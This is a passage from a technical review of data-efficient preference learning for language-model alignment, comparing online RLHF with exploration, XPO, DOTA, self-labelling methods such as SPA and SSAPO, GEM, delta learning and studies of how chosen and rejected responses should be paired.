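The results also depend on the judge. In the random-selection study, active selection led on harmlessness for all three models when Beaver was the judge, but random selection led for all three when GPT-5-mini was. Lin and colleagues used the same reward model to label pairs and evaluate the results. Melikidze and colleagues evaluated mainly on benchmarks that have their own scoring methods, so a policy cannot score well merely by matching the preferences of the judge that labelled its data. Their result is therefore the most convincing of the four, but it applies to settings with a varied pool of responses and a good initial reward model.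 Running DRTS on responses from a single policy would show how much of its advantage remains without the varied pool.

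## Updating the model while labels arrive

ActiveUltraFeedback drew its responses from a fixed pool of other models. In online preference learning, the model being trained generates the responses itself, and it is updated on each batch of labels before generating more. Google DeepMind's system, which needed a tenth as many labels as ordinary RLHF, works this way.

### Why fresh responses can teach more per label

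One reason is coverage: a fixed dataset may contain nothing like the responses that the policy writes later in training.

Fresh responses also stay close to the policy's current quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information from one comparison about the gap between two rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the better response's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for two equally good responses. With a reward gap of 4, p is 0.98 and the information falls to 0.018, so measuring the gap equally precisely takes about 14 times as many comparisons. A much weaker response nearly always loses, whether its opponent is good or excellent. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument against online methods that keep taking one response in each pair from a much weaker model.

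Lopsided pairs can still be good training data for the policy, as they were in ActiveUltraFeedback, but their labels reveal little about rewards.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the coverage explanation in an earlier paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of people. Offline runs trained a small policy directly on these labels. Online runs first trained a preference model on the same labels, then used it to label the policy's new responses. Both used the IPO loss. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave a higher win rate, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets, although it used no extra labels from the large model.

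Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them and trained offline on them. This gave offline training the same coverage as online training, but it helped noticeably on only one of the four datasets. Pairs generated by a finished, much better policy did not help much either. Offline training did improve when the responses came from a model close to the starting model. Heavy shuffling of the online data did a lot of harm, while light shuffling did none, so a comparison seems most useful soon after the policy generates the responses, though some delay is acceptable.

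### One round of the DeepMind algorithm

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had undergone SFT, and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human raters. It scored both responses and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into each response's probability of winning. It then drew the winner at random according to those probabilities, so the worse response sometimes won, as it does with human raters.

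Each round of the full algorithm goes as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. It picks every token (a word or part of a word) at random from the five it considers most probable.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, estimates who would win each of the 120 possible pairs for a prompt. The pair on which the 100 estimates vary most goes to the rater.
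3. The reward model takes a training step on the 64 new labels, and then each network in the ensemble does the same.
4. The policy takes a training step, with the updated reward model as its judge. It learns from the labelled pair and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It also writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, which nobody labels, and learns from the two best and two worst of those.

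The variation in step 2 measures how much the networks' predictions differ, which is separate from how close the two responses are in quality. If all 100 networks give a response a 50% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero, because they all predict that the two responses are equally good. If half give it 90% and half give it 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is right. In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

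To stop the networks from converging on one answer, each adds its output to that of a paired network with fixed random weights. The whole ensemble adds less than 5% to the reward model's parameter count.

InfoMax, the similar rule in ActiveUltraFeedback, did badly with DPO partly because it kept selecting responses from erratic small models, which cannot happen when every response comes from the current policy. The labelled pair also matters less as training data for the policy, because three of every four pairs in step 4 contrast responses with high and low predicted rewards. The algorithm collects labels where the reward model's predictions are uncertain, but trains the policy mostly on pairs with a large difference in predicted reward.

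### The nudge

For a response y that the reward model expects to beat its rival with probability p, the policy's parameters move in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(y | x)

minus a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's own recent parameters. The small positive number ε is what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Each pair enters the update in both orders. Suppose p is 0.8 for the better response, and ε is 0.05 (an invented value). The update then raises the better response with a force of 0.35 and lowers the worse one with a force of 0.25. Without the nudge, both forces would be 0.30.

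Without the nudge, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Reverting to an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but produced worse policies than training with the nudge did.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain why such a small change works. A plausible guess is that it counteracts likelihood displacement. Step 1 samples only from the five most probable tokens, so adding a constant on average shifts probability towards those tokens and away from the many thousands of others. If the responses came exactly from the policy's own distribution, the constant would on average have no effect, because a policy cannot raise the probability of everything it writes.

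### What each part contributes

| Version | Pair that the rater sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two random responses from the starting model | Sets the target with 200,000 labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Two random responses from a recent policy; both models start again from scratch every 25,600 labels | Better than offline |
| Online, without a reward model | Fresh responses, with labels updating the policy directly | Somewhat better than offline, far behind online RLHF |
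| Online, without the nudge | Two of 16 fresh responses, at random | Improves, then collapses |
| Online RLHF | Two of 16 fresh responses, at random | Much better than offline |
| Online RLHF with exploration | The pair with the most disagreement | Reaches the target with fewer than 20,000 labels |

The tenfold saving is for the algorithm in the last row, which combines online updates, the nudge and exploration. Asghari and colleagues plot the other versions but report a ratio of labels only for this one. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of exploration fairly well. Apart from how they choose pairs, the two algorithms differ only in the part of the reward model that turns its internal representation into a score, and enlarging that part did not help the other algorithms. Active selection beat random selection in this study but not in the one by Oh and colleagues, which selected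 pairs using the policy's own implicit margins.

The comparison is reasonably fair to offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues tuned all four main algorithms by trial and error, used about the same number of parameters in each, and used the best checkpoint for offline RLHF. The reduction in labels doesn't seem to depend on generating far more text. The full algorithm generates 32 responses per label, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline RLHF generates two responses per label and, if it trains in batches of the same size, another two per label in policy training, for a total of about 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

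### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the SFT model,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

Let a₁ and b₁ belong to the online algorithm and a₀ and b₀ to offline RLHF. If the online algorithm has n labels, offline RLHF reaches the same win rate with m labels when

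(m/a₀)^(−b₀) = (n/a₁)^(−b₁), so m = a₀ (n/a₁)^(b₁/b₀)

The gain is m/n, which has the form

gain(n) = C · n^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

for some constant C. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every budget. The projection has it rising from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, a hundredfold increase for 50 times as many labels. So 50^(b₁/b₀ − 1) = 100, which gives b₁/b₀ = 1 + log 100 / log 50 ≈ 2.2. In other words, if ten times as many labels cut offline RLHF's losses by 10%, they would cut the online algorithm's by about 20%.

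The result is very sensitive to this ratio. Starting from the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 2 would give a gain of 500 at a million labels, and a ratio of 1.5 would give about 70. Asghari and colleagues don't report the fitted values of a and b. Extrapolated to smaller datasets, the formula gives a gain of 1 at about 2,800 labels, so a team with fewer than that might save nothing. This break-even point is very rough because both headline figures are rounded.

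A million labels is 50 times the budget at which the tenfold saving was measured, and five times the number of training prompts. The offline curve must be extended much further, from 200,000 labels to a billion, a 5,000-fold increase. The projected thousandfold saving therefore depends mostly on the chosen formula, which assumes that both win rates keep climbing towards 100% along the same kind of curve. Earlier experiments found that RLHF can level off instead. If offline RLHF levelled off at 80%, no number of labels would let it match an online policy at 85%, and the gain would be infinite. If the online algorithm levelled off below the offline one, its advantage would eventually disappear.

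### Simulated raters and real ones

The simulator that labelled the training pairs also calculated the win rates, on 1,000 prompts that the policy had not trained on, and no person judged the final responses. If the simulator's preferences are unusual, a policy that learns them quickly will still look data-efficient. The simulator's choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the algorithm's reward model assumes. Real raters are less consistent, and an ensemble could treat their disagreements as uncertainty that more labels would resolve, and use the label budget on them.

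Real raters are also slower. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round has to wait for its labels. If people needed an hour per batch, the run would take 13 days of continuous work, whereas offline labelling can happen all at once. Tang and colleagues found a tolerance for light shuffling, which suggests that raters could work a few batches behind the policy, but Asghari and colleagues did not try this.

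The prompts come from an internal Google collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to tune settings such as ε again. Asghari and colleagues put the savings of earlier active methods at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

### Why a reward model might need fewer labels

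DPO was appealing because it removed the reward model, but the versions of the DeepMind algorithm without a reward model were not competitive with those that had one. One advantage of a reward model is that it can score the 14 responses per prompt that no rater sees. There is also a theoretical argument that reward models learn more from the labels.

The preference labels contain all the information available for training. Training a reward model on them can only lose some of it, and sampling from the policy cannot add any. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and direct training on preferences arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. The proof also requires perfect optimisation, which no real training run achieves.

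Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF has a practical advantage because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A simple rule may be enough to recognise a good summary, even if writing one is hard. A few comparisons can then teach the reward model that rule, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that score well under that rule. On this account, the reward model can be as large as the policy, as long as what it has to learn is simpler.

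*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows by calculation that a reward that depends on few features can require a policy that depends on many. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy writes one token at a time, so the probability it gives to an early token has to reflect how good all the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to write them.

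In one example, responses are two tokens long and the reward depends on only k of d features. With n labels, the best reward estimate has an error that shrinks as (k log d)/n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward cannot shrink faster than d/n. If 10 of 10,000 features are relevant, k log d is about 92, so the reward model would need roughly a hundredth as many labels as DPO, ignoring constants.

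The advantage is smaller with realistic numbers. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, the same formula gives a saving of only 1.6 to 2.9 times. The fast rate also applies to a method that searches over every possible set of k features, which is impractical at this size. The practical alternative has a weaker guarantee, which is no better than the limit on DPO at the dataset sizes where that limit is proved.

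Shi and colleagues also trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. A reward model predicted preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and the gap widened as the number of pairs fell. The experiment measured the accuracy of rewards, not the quality of responses, and Tang and colleagues had found little connection between a policy's accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of its responses. When Shi and colleagues weakened the reward model by freezing most of its layers, DPO produced the better policy. A team with few labels therefore has reason to train a reward model if the team starts from a model good enough to learn the task.

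### Exploration inside the DPO loss

Other researchers have tried to add exploration to online DPO without a separate reward model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proposed XPO, which minimises

DPO loss + α · Σ log π(ỹ | x)

In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference model. The sum runs over all the reference model's responses so far, and α sets the strength of the effect. Minimising the extra term shifts probability from ordinary responses to unusual ones. The policy can discover good responses this way, and the label corrects it when an unusual response is bad.

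Xie and colleagues justify this with an example in which sampling from the policy is not enough. The reference model almost never produces the better of two possible responses, and online DPO can fail to find it for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, with one label per round. That is about 134,000 labels at β = 0.01, but only six at β = 0.05. The result requires β to be below about 0.087, so it does not cover the common setting of 0.1. Exploration therefore matters most when β is small, which lets the policy move far from the reference model.

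A proof for XPO shows that the number of labels needed to come within an error ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε², multiplied by a measure of how widely the possible policies differ. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, but the reference model no longer has to cover the best responses.

In practice, XPO improved only slightly on iterative DPO. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with two responses per prompt and a preference model as judge. With the same amount of data, XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO, and scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9. They warn that using another random seed can change these scores by three or four points, which is more than either gain. On school mathematics, XPO scored three points higher.

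XPO's guarantee has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards because, as explained earlier, comparisons with the reference model become lopsided as the policy improves. Xie and colleagues kept the reference model because drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, compromises by holding the source of the second response fixed for a while and then replacing it with the latest policy. It also bases the exploration bonus on the predicted chance of winning against that source rather than on the predicted reward. The number of labels in its guarantee grows only polynomially with the reward range.

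Many teams already have a preference dataset when they begin. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines such a dataset with XPO by adding a fixed number of randomly chosen old pairs to the new ones in each round. The old pairs cover part of the space of responses, leaving less to explore. They don't have to include near-optimal responses, although guarantees for purely offline training do require them. Bose and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting, this mixture can beat the best possible result of either purely offline or purely online training. The method reduces the number of new labels needed, but a project that has to buy its offline dataset first would need to count those labels too.

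### DOTA and the cost of generating responses

When a reward model supplies the labels, online DPO uses compute mainly to generate responses and train on them. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DOTA, which reduces the compute needed for both by choosing prompts before the policy answers them. Iterative BeeS, by contrast, generates and scores every response before discarding most of the pairs.

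DOTA divides the prompts into clusters, about 125 for Anthropic's HH dataset. So that prompts with similar answers end up together, it first generates pairs for 3% of the prompts and uses them to adjust the model that measures similarity. Then it repeatedly picks a cluster, generates pairs for a few of its prompts, has a Skywork reward model label them, and computes for each pair

log π(y⁻ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x)

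A preference pair's score is high when the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. DOTA next samples from the cluster with the highest average score so far, after adding a bonus for clusters it has rarely sampled. Once DOTA has covered 30% of the prompts, the policy trains on the pairs, and the process repeats for three iterations.

The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks with definite answers, after training on HH prompts. Computation is in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

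| Model | Score, random 30% | Score, DOTA | Score, all prompts | Computation, DOTA | Computation, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.25 | 42.79 | 42.43 | 5.97 | 19.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.44 | 52.60 | 52.90 | 3.42 | 10.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.89 | 45.57 | 45.79 | 1.88 | 6.31 |

DOTA performs as well as training on every prompt with less than a third of the computation, and clearly better than training on a random 30% of prompts, which takes almost the same computation. These results are averages of three runs. DOTA also kept its advantage over other selection methods on open-ended questions with a weaker reward model.

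Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They argue that a high score means a large gradient, but their own derivation shows that every pair has nearly the same weight when the policy is close to the reference model. The size of the gradient then depends mainly on the gradient of the difference in log-probabilities, which cannot be inferred from the size of the difference. The score also adds up log-probabilities without adjusting for length. Longer responses usually have lower totals, so DOTA may favour pairs in which the longer response won.

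DOTA's threefold saving is in computation, and an existing reward model supplied all the labels. Since DOTA labels pairs for only 30% of the prompts in each iteration, it might reduce human labelling by a similar factor. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, as they used people only to check 300 of the final judgements.

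## Making preference pairs with few or no human labels

DOTA took its labels from a reward model trained on a large set of comparisons. Other methods use no separate judge and take the label from the policy, from which of two models is larger, or from choices that users make anyway. This can cut labelling costs to almost nothing, but these methods still need some signal of which response is better, and any fault in that signal passes into the policy.

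### Growing a small labelled seed

Spread Preference Annotation (SPA) starts with a small labelled set, the seed, and has the policy label everything else. After DPO training, a model has an implicit reward for any response, including responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, used this reward as the judge:

1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral SFT model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of the dataset.
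2. The resulting model wrote two responses to each of 8,000 new prompts.
3. They computed each response's implicit reward, comparing the current model with the original SFT model, and marked the response with the higher reward as chosen.
4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, using its own state at the start of the round as the reference model.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 with 20,000 new prompts and then with 30,000.

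In a test of the second round, labelling with the comparison to the SFT model in step 3 raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.6% to 15.1%, while labelling by the current model's probability alone raised it only to 12.8%. A response can be probable just because it is short or conventional, and dividing by the SFT model's probability removes much of that effect.

The table shows the main results. PairRM is the small ranking model mentioned earlier.

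| Training | Labelled pairs | Length-controlled | Raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed | 2,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.81 |
| DPO on all of UltraFeedback | About 60,000 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 6.87 |
| Iterative DPO, a copy of the SFT model as judge | 2,000 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 6.67 |
| Iterative DPO, PairRM as judge | 2,000, plus about 500,000 used to train PairRM | 11.9 | 9.5 | 6.98 |
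| SPA | 2,000 | 15.4 | 21.1 | 6.94 |

SPA did better than DPO trained on the full dataset, but that DPO run learned from other models' responses, so some of SPA's lead may come from on-policy data. The run with PairRM is a fairer comparison because it also used the policy's own responses. SPA beat it by 3.5 length-controlled points, or 2.5 without an extra protection against wrong labels, but PairRM was slightly ahead on MT-Bench. SPA barely improved coding and made mathematics worse.

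Self-labelling only spreads the information in the seed data over more prompts, so the seed data still limits the result. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 10.4% with about 500 seed pairs, 16.2% with 2,000 and 18.5% with 6,000. Three random seed sets of 2,000 pairs gave 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4%. The gain was smaller for a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which went from 24.2% after DPO on the seed data to 25.0% after SPA.

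Kim and colleagues call the seed labels human, but GPT-4 produced them, so the experiment shows a reduction in AI labels. Ordinary RLAIF would use a judge model to label the 58,000 new pairs, at a cost of about $64 at the GPT-4o price given earlier. The same number of human labels would cost nearly $39,000. SPA therefore makes financial sense mainly where no language model is a competent judge and people have to supply the labels.

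### How a wrong label reinforces itself

If the implicit reward gives one response a 50.5% chance of being better, SPA still records it as a definite win. Each round uses the current model as the reference, so every margin starts at zero and DPO pushes the two responses apart with a weight of 0.5. Had the label stayed at 50.5%, the weight would have been 0.505 − 0.5 = 0.005, a hundred times smaller. If the label is wrong, the next model makes the same mistake with more confidence when it labels new pairs.

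The labels seem to be consistently biased towards longer responses, and this bias doesn't cancel out over thousands of pairs as random mistakes partly do. The average response length rose from 901 characters for the SFT model to 1,802 after DPO on the seed, 2,150 after the first round of self-labelling and 2,749 after the second. Between the second and third rounds, the raw win rate kept rising, from 19.9% to 21.1%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. Kim and colleagues tried subtracting a length penalty from the implicit reward. This shortened the second-round responses to 2,448 characters but lowered the length-controlled win rate to 14.5%.

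SPA's protection against wrong labels looks for the 10% of pairs whose labels the model trusts least. For these, the target becomes a 90% chance that the chosen response wins instead of 100%. To decide which labels to distrust, Kim and colleagues exaggerate what the current round of training has changed:

(1 + λ) · h − λ · h₀

Here h and h₀ are the scores the current and reference models give each possible next token, and λ is at most ½. The result approximates a model trained further in the same direction. This protection raised the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 15.4%.

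The softer target did not help more because, at a margin of zero, it only lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.4, so a wrong label still pushes the model four-fifths as hard in the wrong direction. The exaggerated model also shares the biases of the model it came from. If both favour long answers, both will assign high confidence to labels that wrongly prefer the longer answer.

*Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same seed size and numbers of prompts but assumes that some self-labels are wrong. Its algorithm, SSAPO, trains the policy against an imaginary adversary that shifts the margins across all the pairs to make the loss as large as possible, with the average shift limited to ε. The policy then trains on pairs reweighted to match this worst case.

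The best setting was ε = 0.01, which allows an average margin shift of only 0.01. Reversing the label of a pair with a margin of 0.5 changes the margin to −0.5, a shift of 1, so the allowance covers such reversals in only 1% of pairs. With margins of 0.05, it covers reversals in 10%. SSAPO can therefore prepare the policy for scattered mistakes on close pairs, but a bias that affects most of the labels far exceeds this allowance.

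SSAPO raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate to 24.4%, nine points above SPA's published figure. Only about half of that gap comes from the adversary, because the same system with ε = 0 scored 19.8%. Setting ε to 0.1 also gave 19.8%, so the adversary's benefit depends on tuning. On MT-Bench, SSAPO scored 6.68, below DPO trained on the seed data alone. The reported lead on Llama-3-8B is probably also too large, because Chu and colleagues give SPA 21.9%, whereas Kim and colleagues had reported 25.0%.

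### Using the model's certainty as a score

GEM is a method for fields such as medicine and law, where qualified annotators are scarce. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, describe it as few-shot, although it uses 3,000 labelled pairs, more than SPA's seed. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the preferred answers. The model then wrote up to five answers to each prompt, with its reasoning, and they scored each one by

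S = λ · (average entropy at the most uncertain steps) − (entropy at the final answer)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as more tokens become plausible. The score favours answers whose reasoning covers several possibilities and then reaches a firm conclusion. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The next table shows the calculation for three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

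| Answer | Entropy at uncertain steps | Entropy at final answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores, then commits | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Certain throughout | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Never commits | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

This guards against hasty answers, but the formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right. If the model hesitates before reaching a false conclusion, it gets the same score as it would for a true one, and training makes the false conclusion more probable. The human labels can't correct this directly because they aren't part of the score, whereas in RLAIF a judge model at least reads the answer.

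In the GEM paper's own tests, however, the trained model predicted 77.1% of UltraFeedback preferences correctly, compared with 66.1% for DPO on the same 3,000 pairs. On medical answers, the figures were 78.2% and 70.1%, although some of those labels may have come from heuristics instead of experts. Keeping the entropy scores but replacing the group update with DPO gave 74.5% on UltraFeedback and 73.0% on medical answers, so both parts contributed.

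The results on school mathematics are harder to believe. GEM's accuracy on the GSM8K test was 55.6%, against 50.2% for DPO and 40.1% for SFT. But *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.7% on the same test for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. The testing conditions may have differed, or the initial fine-tuning may have made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at mathematics, with GEM then recovering part of the loss.

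### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues build preference pairs without having a person or model judge the responses. They take the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model in the same family. The smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, but GPT-4o agreed with the assumed ranking in 80.5% of pairs. Because the ranking does not depend on the policy being trained, labelling mistakes cannot compound from round to round as they can in SPA.

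Neither response in a preference pair has to be as good as what the policy already writes. Geng and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three headings chosen over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the responses and went far past both. This is useful if more of a quality is always better, but otherwise it is a problem.

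The main experiment started from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model and used the roughly 270,000 prompts in Tulu 3's preference data. Scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
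| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | Several models, some with over 70B parameters | 63.0 |

The best pairs matched the original data without the GPT-4o judgements, which Geng and colleagues estimate would cost about $10,000. Generating the responses took about 6% as much computation as it did for the original data. The recipe also worked on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 using the original data.

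The chosen responses are weak only on average. On MATH, the harder mathematics benchmark, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the starting model scored 31.2, so the starting model's rise to 42.6 after training on Qwen's responses could be ordinary imitation. The Llama pairs are better evidence that weaker responses can improve a model. Llama 3B scored slightly lower than the starting model on GSM8K, at 75.7 against 76.0, yet training on its responses raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

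Geng and colleagues also prove that this can work in a much simpler setting, where the models are linear classifiers. Let a, b and s be the alignment of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student with the correct classifier, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With suitable training settings, the student improves if

(a − b) · (1 − s²) > s · (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors)

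With a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and s = 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. Both teachers are far worse than the student, but their shared errors cancel in the subtraction, and the difference points roughly in the right direction. When a classifier has very many parameters, unrelated errors barely overlap, so the right-hand side is close to zero. But real language models learn from similar text, so their errors may well be related.

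The difference between the models also has to be large enough. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved until the average gap in GPT-4o's scores reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training (likelihood displacement), and in these pairings the rejected response was often better than anything the student would have written.

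Olmo 3's developers used this idea to make the 125,000 unjudged pairs described earlier. They still labelled the pairs by model size, but they took the chosen responses from a strong model, so Olmo 3 provides no further evidence on whether weak chosen responses work. Pairs of this kind also gave the largest DPO gain in the ActiveUltraFeedback comparison.

Delta learning needs neither the judge used in RLAIF nor a model stronger than the policy, but it gives developers less control over what the policy learns. A developer using RLAIF can instruct the judge to prefer answers that are brief or cautious about medication. With delta learning, the policy learns whatever distinguishes a larger model's answers from a smaller one's. Those differences probably include accuracy and instruction following, but there is no reason to expect them to match people's preferences on tone or values.

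### Does the chosen response have to be good?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tulu 3 SFT model and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. Before DPO, the SFT model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

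| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Replacing the worst rejected response with the second-best one lowered the score by three points, but lowering the quality of the chosen response reduced it by up to eleven. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and changed the rejected ones to widen the quality gap. This added 0.8 points in one case and 1.4 in the other, whereas using better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 and 8.7.

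They conclude that the chosen responses set a limit on what DPO can achieve. Their own formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss is less strict:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ( chosen(y | x) / rejected(y | x) )^(1/β)

chosen(y | x) and rejected(y | x) are the probabilities that y appears as the chosen or the rejected response to x. Suppose responses are either good or poor, and half of the reference model's are good. In the dataset, 30% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones are good, so both sets are worse than the model's own responses. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a good response by (0.3/0.2) / (0.7/0.8) = 1.71, which raises the share of good responses from 50% to 63%. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.71¹⁰, or about 219, and over 99% of the optimal policy's responses are good. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the example has the same structure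 as delta learning.

If the rejected responses come from the reference model, 50% of them are good. At β = 1, the policy then falls to 30% good, the same as the chosen responses. The limit that Pan and colleagues describe therefore applies when the policy supplies the rejected responses. They tested a version of this by keeping the chosen responses fixed and sampling the rejected ones from the policy during training. DPO scored 37.6%, barely more than the 35.8% from SFT on the chosen responses alone.

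Preference pairs are commonly made by matching the best sampled response with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt from the policy, scored them with a reward model and tried different pairings. These are the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the best of the 200 was always the chosen response.

| Rejected response | Win rate |
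|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 43.1 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean reward | 48.1 |
| One standard deviation below | 47.8 |
| At the mean | 47.7 |
| One standard deviation above | 38.1 |
| Two standard deviations above | 25.9 |

Rejected responses ranging from average to clearly poor worked about equally well. Using the worst response worked less well, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting because those pairs had the lowest training loss. The worst of 200 responses may be so obviously broken that the policy learns little by avoiding it.

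They recommend choosing the best of many samples and rejecting the worst of five. They use the worst of five to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean, though on a bell curve it averages only about 1.2 below. The table suggests that this discrepancy makes little difference. The extra computation is a bigger concern. With 400 samples per prompt, their method reached 49.1%, compared with 48.2% for an earlier published result that used the best and worst of only five. The 0.9-point gain required 80 times as many responses and reward scores.

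The three studies agree fairly well that the rejected response has to be clearly worse than the chosen one, and that making it worse still adds little and can do harm. They disagree about the chosen response. Geng and colleagues found that improving it hardly helped once it was about as good as the policy's own responses, while Pan and colleagues kept seeing gains. The choice of benchmark explains some of the disagreement. When Pan and colleagues compared better and worse chosen responses with a large gap, the difference was 8.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.7 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven benchmarks, most of which have definite answers. The reward model Pan and colleagues used to rank responses may also give high scores to the same qualities as AlpacaEval's judge.

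The quality of the chosen responses doesn't explain why the 72B-over-14B pairs failed, since those responses were excellent. A team without a judge can probably get much of the benefit by choosing a larger model's responses over a smaller one's. A good reward model is better used to improve the chosen responses than to find worse rejected ones.

### Learning from users' own comparisons

Chat services sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. These labels cost almost nothing, and users know what they wanted from their question, while a judge model in RLAIF has to infer it. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and some click at random.

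Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless ones without checking any answers. The two responses come from different models, one better than the other. If careful users prefer the better model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

½ + η · (μ − ½)

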